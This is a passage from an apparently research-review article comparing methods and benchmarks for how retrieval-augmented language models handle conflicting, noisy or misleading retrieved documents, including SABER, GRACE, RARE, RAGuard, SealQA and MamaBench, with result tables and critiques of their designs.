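Other methods try to assess both sources for each question. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SABER, a system that separately assesses whether the model's answer from memory is right and whether its answer from the document is right. The model reasons through the question several times from memory and several times from the document, then evaluates each chain of reasoning. Two small classifiers use the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that each answer is right. If only one probability passes a threshold, SABER returns that answer, and if both pass, it returns the more probable one. If neither passes, it either abstains or returns the more probable answer, depending on the setting.

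Zhu and colleagues score answers against the truth, so a planted answer from ConFiQA now counts as wrong. They also report a conflict score, which is the average of two accuracies, one on questions where only the document leads to the right answer and one on questions where only memory does. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, without abstention. CR-DPO is a training method from the study by Huang, Chen and colleagues that tested the token-probability correction.

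| Question set | Accuracy: memory only | Accuracy: with document | Accuracy: CR-DPO | Accuracy: SABER | Conflict score: CR-DPO | Conflict score: SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 31.2 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 68.6 | 82.5 |
| ConflictQA | 22.7 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| ConflictBank | 23.5 | 69.4 | 52.3 | 80.2 | 68.0 | 92.5 |
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 57.1 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 92.3 | 82.6 |
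| Natural Questions | 41.3 | 46.7 | 61.2 | 52.1 | 76.4 | 69.2 |

SABER did best on the sets designed around conflicts, and CR-DPO was clearly ahead on Natural Questions. SABER's lower conflict score on TriviaQA may not mean much. On the questions where only the document helped, SABER got 66.7% right and CR-DPO got 95.8%. But nearly all the figures in that column are multiples of 1/24, so there were probably only 24 such questions, of which SABER got 16 right and CR-DPO got 23.

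The conflict score gives equal weight to both kinds of conflict, which is the same as assuming that a equals b. On ConFiQA, SABER raises the conflict score by almost 24 points over ordinary RAG's 58.7, but it raises accuracy by only 1.4 points. Much of the improvement in the conflict score is on conflicts that make up a small part of the set. SABER also needs the model's activations, and Zhu and colleagues tested it only on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

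#### Adding the reliability of the collection

SABER has no setting for how reliable the documents are overall, which *Don't Pick a Winner* argues every method needs. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and abstaining earns nothing. If the document is right with probability b and the model's memory with probability a, always copying the document scores 2b − 1 on average, and always answering from memory scores 2a − 1. The first score rises linearly with b and the second stays constant, so they cross at b = a. A system that knows b can switch at that point and never do worse than either rule. The paper proves more generally that the score of any rule fixed in advance is a straight line in b, and that the best possible score is a curve that never falls below any such line.

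To test the argument, the paper introduces GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only its context, a set of linked facts. The context is either correct, missing a fact, wrong, or both correct and wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the context or let the model choose scored 64 to 72 with correct contexts and −57 to −74 with wrong ones. None of the thirteen existing methods tested did well on both types of context.

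One of them, AdaCAD, compares the model's word probabilities with and without the context. The more they differ, the further it pushes the answer towards the context. The size of the difference shows that the sources conflict but not which one is wrong. With wrong contexts, Llama-3.1-8B's average difference was 0.375 when its own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't. On 267 questions that Llama could answer without context, a wrong context led AdaCAD to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt. With correct contexts, AdaCAD had the best score of any method.

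The proposed alternative has the model write down what it knows about each fact in the context, in six separate runs. A fact that it states every time is more likely to be true than one that it states once. A small trained network turns these notes into confidence levels, and a classifier estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right. For answers that come from the context, the system then adjusts P to the reliability that the user expects:

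logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, π is the share of contexts that the user expects to be right, and π₀ is the share that were right in the training data, 25%. If the classifier gives a document's answer a probability of 50% and the user expects 90% of documents to be right, the odds rise from 1 to 27 and the probability to 96%. The system answers if the best candidate has a probability above 50%, and otherwise abstains.

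On GRACE, this method scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. In tests that mixed correct and wrong contexts, with π set to the true share of correct ones, its lead over the best competing method with Qwen was 25.7 points when a tenth of the contexts were correct and 21.3 points when half were. The lead disappeared as the share approached 100%, where always following the context is the best policy.

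These results come from the data used to develop the system, and a real user would have to guess π. On ClashEval, with the settings fixed in advance, the Llama version scored −29.1, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. It beat an ordinary prompt by 11.1 points but lost to GenRead, which ignores the document and scored −9.5. GenRead had an advantage because 89% of the documents were altered, but it was 53.9 points behind on the unaltered ones. The classifier was also overconfident on ClashEval's passages, giving an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

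Judging the sources helps little when the model's own knowledge is too limited. On a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt, and setting π to 0.99 raised its score only to 8.8.

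## Tests on whole systems and real search results

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents and often had a language model write them. In a working system, a retriever supplies the documents, which changes how often bad ones appear and which other documents appear with them.

Retrieval errors depend partly on how the user words the query. Misspelling a name or leaving out a year changes which passages the retriever returns, and may make them worse. False documents are also ranked against true ones. A page that names Haruki Murakami as the 2022 Nobel laureate reaches the reader only if it ranks close to the many pages that name Annie Ernaux, and it will usually arrive with some of them. False documents should also be much rarer than in RGB's counterfactual test. A system that searches again can replace poor results, although in DeclineCraft extra searches made models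 less likely to abstain.

To separate the retriever's failures from the reader's, we can write a whole system's accuracy as

accuracy = h·r + (1 − h)·m

where h is the share of questions for which the answer reaches the prompt, r is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and m is its accuracy on the rest, where it has to rely on memory or guess. A fall in h is retrieval loss, and a fall in r is reading loss.

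### Replacing retrieved passages at random

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tracked both losses for 500 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A dense retriever searched 20,958 paragraphs, cut into chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, and FLAN-T5-base, a small and old Google model, answered from the results. To simulate poor retrieval, each retrieved chunk was given a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced by a random one.

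Hit@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the k retrieved chunks comes from the paragraph that the question is about. F1 here measures the overlap in words between the response and the reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "Annie Ernaux" and the response is "writer Annie Ernaux", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

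Raising the replacement rate from 10% to 30% cut Hit@k from 0.711 to 0.561 and mean F1 from 0.548 to 0.442. The test's design explains almost all of the fall in Hit@k. If each question depended on one chunk, that chunk would remain 70% of the time instead of 90%, which would lower Hit@k from 0.711 to 0.553.

The fall in F1 is more informative because, at 19.3%, it almost matches the 19.5% fall in the share of prompts containing the answer, so nearly all of the fall in F1 came from retrieval. The last column of the next table shows this more directly. It divides exact matches by the number of prompts that contain the answer, which estimates r if the model rarely answers correctly when the prompt lacks the answer. All figures are percentages.

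| Condition | Hit@k | Answer in the prompt | Exact match | Exact match where the answer is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of chunks replaced | 71.1 | 67.2 | 42.1 | 63 |
| 20% replaced | 63.9 | 60.4 | 37.3 | 62 |
| 30% replaced | 56.1 | 54.1 | 33.9 | 63 |
| 2 chunks, none replaced | 72.6 | 69.9 | 45.5 | 65 |
| 3 chunks, none replaced | 77.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 | 64 |
| 4 chunks, none replaced | 80.7 | 77.8 | 40.8 | 52 |
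| 5 chunks, none replaced | 83.4 | 79.6 | 36.7 | 46 |

Random replacement left the reader's accuracy almost unchanged, but random chunks are usually off-topic, and Amiraz and colleagues found that the most distracting passages are those a retriever ranks highly. The result therefore doesn't show that readers cope well with retrieval errors.

Retrieving more chunks had the opposite effect. More prompts contained the answer, but the reader used it less often. Muthyam suggests that the extra text diluted the model's attention or that the program cut off part of the prompt. The second explanation deserves more weight than the paper gives it. The question came after the chunks, and the program limited the input to 512 tokens, so it could have cut the question from a long prompt. With five chunks, exact match was only 19.6% at 120 tokens per chunk but 45.4% at 140, a gap that diluted attention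 alone is unlikely to explain.

Cutting the paragraphs into 80-token chunks and discarding very short leftovers made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable before any search took place, compared with three with 140-token chunks.

### RARE: altered questions, altered documents and real retrieval

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, compared constructed errors with real retrieval on the same questions. They collected annual reports of large US companies, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes, most of them from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1 extracted facts as linked pairs of entities, such as (Luxembourg, implemented, free public transport). A program joined the facts into a graph, and a language model wrote questions that required either one fact or several connected ones. Another model graded the questions and removed poor ones. This left 48,322 questions, about 6,000 of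 them in the test set. Because the process is automatic, it can produce new questions as new reports appear.

RARE uses questions in their original form and in four altered forms, with changed characters, changed words, rewritten grammar or added irrelevant information. It also uses two altered versions of the passage with the answer. One lacks the answer, and the other is machine-translated into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer. For real retrieval, three dense retrievers each supply their top three passages. None of the alterations adds a false answer, so RARE mainly tests noise robustness and abstention.

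What counts as a robust response depends on a no-document probe:

- If the model answers correctly without documents, it must answer correctly whatever documents it receives.
- If it doesn't, it must answer correctly when the documents contain the answer, and otherwise reply "no such info".

The overall score is the share of robust responses over all combinations of questions and documents:

robustness = (1 / |Q||D|) Σ Σ f(φ(q′, d′), a)

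Here Q and D are the sets of question and document versions, φ(q′, d′) is the model's response to one combination, a is the reference answer, and f is 1 for a robust response and 0 otherwise. Each separate score is measured by varying only the question, only the passage or only the retriever. The results for six of the nine models follow, in percent.

| Model | Overall | Altered questions | Altered documents | Real retrieval |
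|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.6 | 58.6 | 49.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.7 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.2 | 62.7 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7 | 54.9 | 47.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.1 |

Seven of the nine models scored 4 to 20 points higher with real retrieval than with documents altered to contain errors. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, whose results contradict the paper's claim that altered documents are consistently the weakest point.

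The instructions probably make models look weaker on altered documents than they are. The prompt told models to answer strictly from the context and to reply "no such info" if the context was unrelated to the question. Suppose a model can recall a company's 2024 sales from memory and receives the passage with that figure deleted. If it follows the prompt and declines to answer, the scoring rule counts the response as a failure. Models that can answer more questions from memory risk this penalty more often.

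RARE also leaves out much of the interaction between the query and the retriever. It tests altered questions only with the correct passage and real retrieval only with the original question, so neither score measures whether a typing error makes the retriever miss the answer. The real-retrieval score also combines correct answers with correct refusals, so it doesn't separate failures to retrieve the answer from failures to use the retrieved text.

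### RAGuard: misleading posts from Reddit

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used political discussion as a source of naturally misleading text in *Worse than Zero-shot?*. Their benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. They reduced the ratings to true and false, then used Google to find Reddit posts about each claim, 16,331 in all.

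GPT-4 then read each post with its claim and decided whether the post supported or contradicted the claim. A post counted as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. Of the posts, 11.1% were misleading, 16.4% were supporting and the rest were unrelated. A misleading post doesn't have to contain anything false. In one case, a model treated a user's complaint, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as evidence for a claim about a tax increase.

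The models had to answer "true" or "false", and the prompt warned them that the context might be irrelevant or incorrect. The table shows their accuracy without documents, with one or five posts retrieved from the whole collection, and with only misleading posts.

| Model | No documents | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
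| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mean of all eight models | 65.0 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 36.5 |

Misleading posts lowered average accuracy by 28.5 points, whereas ordinary retrieval from the same collection lowered it by 3.4 points with one post and 4.6 with five. The comparison isn't exact, because only 788 claims have a misleading post and those claims may be harder. Even so, a test that supplies only bad documents gives a poor estimate of how much accuracy a system loses in ordinary use.

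Every model still did worse with retrieval than without it. But Reddit is an unusual source for fact-checking, and the models had already learned many of the claims in training. Retrieval from official statistics or news archives could easily improve the results.

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues report that the retriever returned a misleading post for 21.3% of claims when it fetched one post, and at least one for 44.8% when it fetched five. These figures are probably too high even for Reddit, because a post that misleads a reader about one claim may be harmless for another. Only 29.8% of the claims have a misleading post of their own, so at least a third of the claims in the 44.8% must involve posts that GPT-4 had labelled misleading for a different claim.

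The selection of posts is partly circular, since posts were labelled misleading because they misled GPT-4. But two other models mostly agreed with the supporting and misleading labels, and GPT-4o was less affected by the misleading posts than the other models.

Corrective RAG, which scores the retrieved documents and searches the web when they look weak, started a web search in 70.1% of cases. Llama 2 still scored lower with this method (37.2%) than without documents (50.6%). No run gave Llama 2 the same posts without correction, so the method may have reduced the drop in score or added to it.

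In a human study, two people with basic political knowledge and two experts judged 64 claims before and after reading a post. The people with basic knowledge became more accurate and the experts stayed about the same, while the models got worse. Four people are too few to show that humans and models differ in general, but the study does show that the posts don't always mislead readers.

### SealQA: questions that search engines handle badly

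*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which Google returns either a mixture of right and wrong answers or nothing useful. The hardest 111 form a subset called Seal-0, which includes a question only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout all failed it in 10 to 15 attempts. The scores therefore don't measure how often search fails in general.

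Their experiments do separate search from reading. The next table shows accuracy on the full set without documents, with search, and with only the documents that support the right answer.

| Model | No documents | With search | Right documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini | 14.6 | 12.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.3 | 15.4 | 49.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9 | 5.9 | 33.5 |

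On SealQA, replacing search with the right documents added 27 to 45 points, but even then no model got more than 57% right. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when it had all the supporting documents. Many SealQA questions require counting, reading a chart or telling similar events apart, so a model can have the right page and still answer wrongly. Some supporting pages may also lack a fact needed for the answer, which would make the models look worse at reading than they are.

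Real search results can also cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. When Pham and colleagues put Google results in DeepSeek-R1's prompt, its accuracy on questions about events before 2024 fell from 35.6% to 14.8%, while its accuracy on questions about 2025 rose from 0% to 5.4%. This resembles the experiments with planted documents, except that the misleading material came from the web. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the main results show DeepSeek-R1's overall accuracy falling from 22.4% to 11.0%, a much larger drop than the one in the table above.

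The way a system searches also affects its score. GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with ChatGPT's built-in search but 14.6% when a program put Google results in its prompt, which was slightly below its score without documents.

In a separate test, Pham and colleagues hid one supporting document among related distractors. When that document came first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 distractors to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The document's position made little difference to GPT-4.1-mini, though it had mattered in the earlier tests of Llama 2.

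People also find these questions hard. Five researchers with unlimited access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best scored 64%. OpenAI's o3 scored 28%.

#### Later scores

GPT-5 did much better than the models Pham and colleagues first tested. At high reasoning effort, it scored 43.2% on Seal-0 with search and 15.3% without. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Complex Reasoning on Seal-0* (2026), lists GPT-5 at 51.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 53.4%, in entries from April 2026. On another leaderboard, AnotherWrapper's *Seal 0* (2026), the highest score in August 2026 was 57.4%, for Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5.

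The two scores for GPT-5 differ by about nine questions, more than the gaps between the leading models. The search tools and settings probably differ between sources, so these figures don't establish a ranking. Some of the progress may also come from leakage, because the questions have been public since 2025 and a model with web access could find the dataset itself. Still, a model can now answer about half of a set on which GPT-4.1 scored zero.

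### A medical test with nearly identical patients

In medicine, a small change in a case can mean that a different passage is needed. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. Clinicians wrote the cases in the voice of a patient or parent. The second case in each pair differs from the first in as few details as possible, such as a symptom, its severity or its timing, but has a different correct diagnosis. The test varies the patient's details and uses no false documents.

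The two descriptions in a pair are so similar that a dense retriever tends to return nearly the same passages for both. Adewuyi and colleagues tried to correct this by extracting the clinical details from each description and running an extra search for any that the first results didn't cover. They also gave the model instructions on how to reason about the case. Adding these parts to GPT-4o one at a time partly separates the effects of retrieval from those of reading.

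| GPT-4o set-up | Both cases right | Only the first right | Failure rate on the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, five passages | 94 | 61 | 39.4% |
| Same, with reasoning instructions | 101 | 62 | 38.0% |
| Same, with extra searches as well | 107 | 60 | 35.9% |

The failure rate covers only pairs in which the model got the first case right. The reasoning instructions added seven fully correct pairs with the same retrieval method, and the extra searches added six. By this measure, reading and retrieval contributed about equally, but both gains are small. The instructions came from an analysis of 113 earlier failures, and if those failures were on the benchmark itself, the gain would be smaller on new patients.

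The experiment can't show how much retrieval contributes to the remaining errors, because it didn't test GPT-4o without documents or with passages that clinicians had confirmed as sufficient. It did test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without documents. Among pairs whose first case the model diagnosed correctly, it got the second case wrong 25.8% of the time without documents and 20.3% of the time with the full retrieval method.

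### How often ordinary searches return false answers

None of these tests measures how often a deployed system receives a false answer to an ordinary question. RAGuard searches only Reddit, and SealQA contains only questions that search engines handle badly. Cattan and colleagues found false information in 5 of 458 sets of Google results, or 1.1%, but they too chose queries likely to produce conflicts.

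This missing number largely determines how much the adoption rates matter. If a share q of queries retrieves both a true and a false answer, and the model adopts the false one with probability a, false documents cause errors in q × a of all responses. *MisleadQA* found an adoption rate of 21% with one true and one false document. At that rate, a q of 1.1% gives about one error in 430 responses, while RAGuard's 21.3% gives about one in 22. The choice of q alone therefore changes the result almost twentyfold. These figures are not forecasts, because the adoption rate comes from questions the models could already answer.

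To measure q, someone would have to draw a random sample from a system's query log, save the documents retrieved for each query and have people check the answers in them. The sample would have to be large, because even if 10 of 1,000 queries returned a false answer, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The result might not apply to a company's internal documents, because a retriever that ranks only by similarity doesn't account for which version of a policy is current. Deliberately planted documents would need separate study, and Tran and colleagues survey the research on them.
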